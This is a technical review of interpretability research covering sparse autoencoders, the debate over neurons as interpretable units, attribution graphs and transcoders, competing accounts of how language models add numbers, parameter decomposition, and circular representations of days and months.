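For each feature, the autoencoder has an encoder direction (a row of $W_e$) that detects it and a decoder direction (a column of $W_d$) that writes it back. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* treats the decoder direction as closer to the network's own direction, because the encoder direction also has to compensate for interference from other features.

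In 2023 Anthropic tried the method on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A rater who did not know which units were which found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 on a scale that went up to 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the replication, about 92% of a dictionary's features were spread over many neurons, 4% were in roughly ten, and 4% were mostly in one. The cut-off for counting a feature as mostly in one neuron was 35% of its squared weight, and the author called the metric crude. Still, if the model uses those features, a researcher who reads its neurons one at a time sees only parts of most of them.

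A year later Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features for a middle layer of the network. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern came from this work. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

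### What goes wrong with the dictionaries

One way to measure what a dictionary misses is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually makes a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact requires replacements at several layers at once, which may do more damage. He thought most papers had hidden this by reporting the rise in prediction error on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the error takes more computing power when it is already low. Gao broadly agreed and added that the usual score, which compares the damage with that from deleting the activation, makes the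 reconstructions look better than they are. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also agreed but warned that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well.

Evidence also casts doubt on the features that an incomplete dictionary does contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) varied only the random starting weights between training runs. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features reappeared in another run. One would expect much better agreement if the features were simply there in the model to be found.

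The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found that a larger dictionary includes features that a smaller one missed, as well as more specific versions of features that the smaller one already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it split many of them further, such as a feature for Einstein that it split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". No size is obviously right, so the number of features in a model may depend on the purpose of counting them.

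*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes another problem, called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can add the first-letter information to the direction for "short" and leave the S feature inactive. Using one active feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction. Someone who relies on the label "begins with S" will wrongly expect that feature to be active on "short", and the list of passages on which it is strongest won't reveal the mistake. Because the loss function favors descriptions with few active features, the dictionary's features may not match the divisions that the model itself makes.

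In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin proposes that a network stores both the identity of features and information about how they combine in the same activations. If so, a method that only separates activations into a sum of features will miss the information about how they combine, however long it is trained.

These problems matter more because dictionaries have also done poorly on a practical task. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it had not been trained on. Probes limited to a few dictionary features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The comparison is fair for tasks with labelled examples, but it is weaker evidence about how well dictionaries help find things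 nobody thought to label, which is what people had most wanted them for.

Steering depends heavily on which features one picks. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the features that best reflect the input seldom have a clear effect on the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times more successful. A label based on the passages that activate a feature is therefore a poor guide to the effect of turning the feature up. Goodfire built its Llama 3 interface around dictionary features but had withdrawn it by February 2026.

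### The case for going back to neurons

Cammarata starts from the examples that had persuaded the field, mostly from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The most famous was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he re-examined the images that activate this neuron and its connections to other neurons, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and rising jets of water or flame also activate it, while soft, round shapes inhibit it. This inhibition makes the new description more than a clever rewording, because "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect round shapes to have any particular effect.

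The other classic example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2020 Cammarata, Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was storing the car in directions it also used for dogs, so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing downstream reads that combination. According to another Chinese account, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, he thinks the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. They had looked like dog neurons because researchers used to study a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible, and InceptionV1's training data contained so many dogs that this procedure tended to produce images of dogs.

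Cammarata thinks the different things a neuron responds to are related. He calls the pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and then comes to respond to others, each close to something it already responds to. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

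He also retrained InceptionV1 with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, this change should have made InceptionV1 do so. DeepTech深科技 reports that the remaining neurons became broader instead, so that a neuron for curves in general replaced detectors for curves at particular angles. This is good evidence about that layer but weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the calculation above favours overlap only for rare features, and curves are common in photographs. A language model, by contrast, has to handle a vast number of things that rarely come up.

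The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the network's architecture. When he added later design improvements but kept the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret throughout.

For language models, his main figure is that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. The term comes from the design of feed-forward layers in recent models. A neuron's activation there is a product:

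$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two sets of input weights and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor works roughly like a gate. When it is open, the second sets the size and sign of the activation, so the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. It adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its output vector. A pole is one of the two signs, and the two poles of a neuron push later layers in opposite directions.

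Cammarata compares his 90% with the result of a project he had started at OpenAI, which in 2023 used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 and judged about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. As DeepTech深科技 points out, the two numbers do not measure the same thing. The models, tools and criteria were all different, and so was the unit. The new audit counts a neuron with one function at each pole as two clean poles, but the old project might well have counted it as a single neuron with no clear function.

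### Testing whether neurons can carry the description

The essay is, by its own description, a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, supplied the measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. They set out three ways in which neurons could fail as units: a neuron might have no identifiable role of its own, it might be strongly active on too many different things for a short description to cover, or its description might be too vague to predict when it fires.

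They first pruned the activations, keeping only the strongest among the experts' neurons on each token and setting the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its extreme values, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. Weak activations are the hardest to explain, but a researcher can ignore most of them if the model barely uses them.

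Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different functions a neuron has. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest in causal importance. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Comparing causes and effects is better than asking whether the activating passages look alike to a person, since two passages that look unrelated may lead the model to do the same thing. But the number of modes depends on the clustering method, and any method finds few groups if it is coarse enough. They therefore included random directions as a baseline. If an arbitrary direction through the same space had as few modes as a neuron, a small number of modes would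 not be evidence in favour of neurons.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A second model uses the description to judge whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| A model simulates the neuron token by token, and the simulated values replace the real ones | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron, for strong activations |
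| A model writes new text meant to activate the neuron | Activates it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The simulation is the hardest of the three tests to pass, because it checks whether the description can stand in for the neuron inside the working model. Distinguishing passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random text is easier, and even a description as loose as "American places" would do quite well. DeepTech深科技 describes a separate test on 200 randomly chosen neurons that used more demanding comparisons. For each neuron, an agent wrote passages that should activate it and passages on similar subjects that should not. Where the descriptions could be properly evaluated, 76% of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. A description can pass all these tests and still omit something the neuron does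 only on rare inputs.

Other groups had reached similar conclusions by different routes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the research laboratory Transluce found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, so a researcher who wants short explanations does not need to train a dictionary. 雷峰网 reports a stronger claim from Cammarata, that dictionary features respond to a several times broader range of inputs than neurons do. If so, the autoencoders may have introduced some of the mixing of concepts they were meant to remove.

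In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked mainly at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description from 2024, based on what activates the neuron, does not mention John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions when described by its inputs, but only one when described by its output. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. This does not rule out neurons that contribute one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another.

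*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on the kind of practical task at which dictionaries had failed. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons have the advantage of needing no labels. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

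### How the numbers depend on the rule

*NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which several AI agents describe a neuron together, starts by contrast from the premise that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, and that a single description of such a neuron is bound to be vague. The disagreement with Goodfire is partly about how much of a neuron's activity to count. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for sea voyages in general and for steam engines, which could be counted as one job with some looser associations or as three jobs. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He regards a single score as a rough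 guide and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

Pruning also involves choices, although it seems more objective. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the other three families of dense models (those that don't use a mixture of experts), though in one of them by a factor of only 1.4.

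The share measures how selective the neurons are, and the number determines how long an explanation of one prediction would have to be. By the second measure, larger models are harder to explain, even if every neuron has a perfect label. This is compatible with Cammarata's account, in which a neuron for cars splits into neurons for many specific cars when the network is larger, but it limits what he can promise based on that account.

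Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons kept also depends on which neurons are counted. The model has one expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when that expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12% for the same rise in loss. Bushnaq's objection to linear scales also applies, since a 2.9% rise in loss may correspond to a good deal of training. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from how the router sorts tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm replaced the router. It is unclear whether this holds for the model Goodfire studied, because its router's choices depend much less on which token it is handling.

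testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt. Researchers want to understand a model's internals largely in order to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on strange text. The post suggests trying patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation of what the model will do should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt.

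### What a readable neuron leaves unexplained

Prominent researchers said the essay had been oversold. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, paraphrases several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the post was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Potts and Hilton were responding to the essay before the companion paper appeared, and the simulation results in particular are more than a hunch. Hilton's objection still holds, because labeling a million parts falls far short of explaining how they work together. Cammarata accepts that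 it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Even perfect labels for the neurons would cover only part of the network. Neurons sit in the feed-forward layers, so their labels do not explain what determines which information attention heads move from one position to another. Even if each neuron had a single, clear meaning, that would not rule out superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons, each with its own output vector, and all of them write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 vectors can be at right angles to one another in that space, so the output vectors must overlap, and every later layer reads from their sum. Cammarata may well be right that the cat-and-car neuron was never evidence for superposition, but the output vectors would still overlap.

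Shone and Dunlap found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so the fact is held by a combination of neurons and not by any single one. The fact is still readable because most of those neurons stand for something related to it, but we can't tell from a list of their labels which neurons pass information to which others.

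## Circuits as graphs of computational steps

A circuit is a graph of the part of a network's computation that is thought to produce a given behaviour. The nodes are units such as attention heads, neurons or features, and the edges are routes by which one unit affects another. Experiments can test each part of the graph. Including a node implies that the behaviour depends on that unit, so ablating it should impair the behaviour. An edge from A to B implies that changing A directly changes B. Leaving a unit out implies that the behaviour would continue without it.

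Barez and colleagues trace the idea to a research programme that Olah and others began in 2020 on image-recognition networks. Researchers later found circuits in language models, including the induction heads described earlier. The nodes in most of those circuits were whole attention heads or feed-forward layers, which do many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented Anthropic's method for drawing a graph of much smaller units. Each graph, called an attribution graph, covers one prompt.

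### Building an attribution graph

The feed-forward networks are the main obstacle. Because they are non-linear, the effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on everything else that is active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into a feed-forward network and uses a few active features to predict what comes out. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

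$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{e}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{d}^{\ell'\to \ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of the feed-forward network. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

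Transcoders are far from perfect substitutes for feed-forward networks. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward networks in a small 18-layer research model with their best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The figure would be higher on ordinary text, because they excluded easy prompts, where the original model gave one token a probability above 80%.

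To study one prompt, researchers add the transcoder's error at each layer and position as a fixed correction and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

With attention and the rescaling factors fixed, features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

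$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. If a "Texas" feature had strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 1 to that feature's input. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand. In a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers combine the three features into one box in the diagram.

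The last step is to test the graph on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers turned down the "Texas" features and turned up the "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is a demanding test because the graph predicted a particular new answer, not just a worse one.

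Other tests in the same papers are weaker because the experimenters hold activity at chosen values up to a certain layer, so features before that layer are bound to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure is a rough guide to how often an expert learns something rather than a success rate.

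Holding attention fixed causes some of the failures. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". An induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but the attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model repeated it. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows the model choosing option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a July 2025 follow-up explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added these interactions to the graphs.

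The graph also doesn't show where the error corrections come from. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace why the model refused.

A graph of active features also omits features that have been switched off. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. An explanation of why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan must therefore include features that are missing from the graph or barely active in it.

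Finally, the transcoder may reach the right output through different steps from those in the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each cover only one layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph misrepresents that process. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and its patched substitute in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

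### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a useful test case because a researcher can run a model on every problem up to a given size, and because three groups have described in different terms how models add.

| Account | Models | Problems | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, using only problems the model gets right | Neurons |
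| Rotation on a helix | GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%), Llama3.1-8B (98.0%) | All 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | Curves in activation space |
| Parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model | 36 + 59, then all 10,000 sums | Transcoder features |

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, patched one component at a time to find out which ones mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward networks in the second half of the model produce the answer. To test this circuit $c$, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed its faithfulness:

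$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}$$

$NL$ is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. It is measured under three conditions: with only the circuit intact, with every component averaged out ($\emptyset$), and with the whole model intact ($M$). The circuit scored 0.96 on average, where 1 would match the whole model. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

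Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons is active. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another type responds when the first number is even. A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern, although an overlap of just over 60% was enough to count as a match. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many possible answers, and the correct one usually gets the highest total. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit their pattern, and by less on other problems.

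Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They fitted the activation for a number $a$ with nine quantities, namely $a$ itself and a sine and cosine for each of four periods:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

Each pair works like the hand of a dial that makes a full turn every $T$ numbers. Together with the straight-line term, the pairs form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the hand on the dial with period 10 makes 0.6 of a turn and then 0.9, a total of one and a half turns, so it ends halfway round, at 5. The hand on the dial with period 100 makes 0.36 of a turn and then 0.59, so it ends 0.95 of the way round, at 95. Other researchers had already found this "Clock" algorithm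 in tiny transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the fitted curve instead of the real activation. At the best layer, the curve had 86% of the effect of the real activation, while a polynomial with the same number of terms had 37%. This is good evidence that the model uses the periodic information. They found that feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$.

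In Anthropic's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeds "the sum is near 92". Together, these two results give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if it had added 6 and 6, but the output was 91.

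Some step like the 6-and-9 combination is unavoidable. A feature that reads directly from the two numbers receives an input of the form $u(a)+v(b)$, and for any such sum

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore cannot be active only when the sum is 5. To detect that sum, the network first needs units for particular combinations of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues call these units lookup-table features.

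The three accounts mostly describe different parts of the same process. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how numbers are stored, Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that respond to them, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the connections between the steps. For example, a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and its activity also corresponds to a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's dial with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues' lookup-table features occur at the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, though they come from a different model.

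Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a single coherent algorithm, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark propose one but allow that it may be one of several methods. The evidence favours the view that models use several. Replacing the most important neurons in GPT-J with periodic formulas preserved only about 75% of the neurons' performance, and Anthropic found features that such formulas cannot describe, including one for sums starting with 95.

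The bag of heuristics comes closest to a list of rules, since many of its entries have the form "if the result is between 150 and 180, favour those numbers". But there are thousands of entries, they fit the neurons only approximately, and the conditions alone do not predict the model's mistakes. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. The Clock is a single short formula, with a gap where the two numbers are combined. Haiku's lookup-table features are a memorised table of one-digit sums, which is a list of rules, but the model combines the table with rough estimates, which are not rules.

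When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder is a second network, and its features may not correspond to anything in the original model. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all the weights as one long vector and look for components that add up to it. Suppose a network uses a single mechanism, spread over several layers, to store the fact that the sky is blue. One component should then contain that mechanism, and deleting it should leave the output unchanged on any input that doesn't need the fact.

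Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, minimises three things at once:

- the difference between the sum of the components and the real weights;
- the difference between the model's output and the output produced by only the few components that seem most important for the input;
- the complexity of those components, roughly the number of separate directions they involve across all layers.

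Braun and colleagues look for the shortest description of the mechanisms a network uses on each input. They tested their method on toy models whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In a model that stored five features in two dimensions, they recovered one component for each feature. In another that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, they recovered one component for each function, even when the neurons were split between two layers. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to choose in advance how many components will be active.

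Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both requirements. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, every piece is multiplied by a random number between its importance and 1, and the output must still match the original. A piece rated 0 can therefore be weakened by any amount or removed altogether, while a piece rated 1 stays intact. A penalty on high ratings ensures that only the necessary pieces get them.

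This version recovered the features of the first toy model almost exactly, where the older method had shrunk them by about 10%. It also worked on a three-layer model that the older method could not handle. The two methods disagreed on the model with 100 functions. The older one had split the output weights into about 100 mechanisms, while the newer one found a single mechanism made of 50 pieces that are always used together. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a badly chosen setting. They are probably right, but they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect, so the correct answer is not always known in advance, even for a toy model.

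*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a real but very small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-70B. The resulting decomposition used roughly 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position. Unlike a transcoder for feed-forward layers, the method also covers attention, where many pieces span several heads. Some early decompositions had pieces that did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along their direction or against it, like the two poles of a neuron. An extra penalty on pieces that are needed too often discourages this.

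With all the pieces included, the model predicted text nearly as well as the original. With only the pieces rated above zero, it did about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Substituting a sparse autoencoder at a single layer of GPT-4 reduced its performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

The main change from 2025 is that training now supplements random removals with a search for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. The finished decomposition withstands a short search fairly well, but a search eight times as long wrecks the output. The claim that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination is therefore only approximately true. Bushnaq and colleagues respond that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

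### From one prompt to a behaviour

An attribution graph explains one run of the model, but we should also be able to use a mechanism to predict what happens on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare their patched model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The patched model's error corrections and attention weights come from a single prompt, and its features may not carry over to other prompts either. When they collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", no feature was active on all twelve, so even a "say 'during'" node could not be the same feature in all twelve graphs.

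One reply is to look at the weights between transcoder features, which are the same for every prompt. But features that never occur together can have large weights between them, because millions of features share the residual stream. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the 36 + 59 graph. Outside such narrow domains, the team found the weights hard to interpret.

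Another reply is to check whether a feature does the same job in unfamiliar contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This is better evidence of a mechanism than graphs of more sums would be, because nothing in the citation looks like an addition problem.

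Work on neurons in 2026 suggests a third reply. Arora and colleagues found that circuits are as sparse in neurons as in dictionary features, so researchers can trace them in neurons, which are the same units on every prompt and need no substitute network. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one dominant pattern of causes and effects, so an edge found on one prompt has a fair chance of appearing on others. In an earlier, similar comparison, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders, but they selected neurons with a simple cut-off on activity, which may have put neurons at a disadvantage.

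Parameter decomposition also gives the same units for every prompt. Its search for damaging removals exposes a weakness in ordinary pruning. Suppose two components push the answer in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so a graph without them looks complete, even though removing only one would change the answer. In a post announcing the 2026 work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers report that this search seemed important for finding the right nodes even in graphs for single prompts. They think this casts some doubt on circuits found in other ways.

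A faithfulness score averaged over many prompts has the same weakness. The arithmetic circuit's score of 0.96 comes from replacing everything outside the circuit at once, so leaving out two components that always cancel each other would not have lowered it. Nikankin and colleagues chose the circuit's components by patching them one at a time, which gave some protection against this because patching only one of such a pair would have changed the answer.

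## Describing representations by their shape and movement

Most circuit nodes have a single strength, but the helix that GPT-J uses for addition needs several numbers to specify a point on it. A single direction represents some quantities poorly. If a model scored the days of the week along one direction, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, moving two days ahead would mean adding 2 from a weekday but subtracting 5 from a weekend day. Sunday and Monday would also be farthest apart, although they are adjacent days. On a circle, which takes two dimensions, moving two days ahead is the same rotation from every starting day.

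### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders. To reconstruct a circle, an autoencoder needs many dictionary entries with similar directions, so they grouped entries by similarity and looked at the part of the activation that each group reconstructs. In some groups, the days of the week or the months lay in order around a circle.

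Points in two dimensions could still come from two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if the axes can be turned so that it splits in one of two ways. Its coordinates may become statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or it may break up into features that are never active together, such as separate features for breeds of dog. A circle does neither. Its horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible vertical ones, and a straight line crosses it at most twice, so most of the points never share a value along any direction. Because real activations are noisy, the test measures degrees:

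$$S=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b),\qquad M_\epsilon=\max_{v,c}\Pr\!\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

$I(a;b)$ is the mutual information between the two coordinates, which is zero if they are independent. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits in one thin strip. A high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$ suggest that a feature cannot be split. The circles for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

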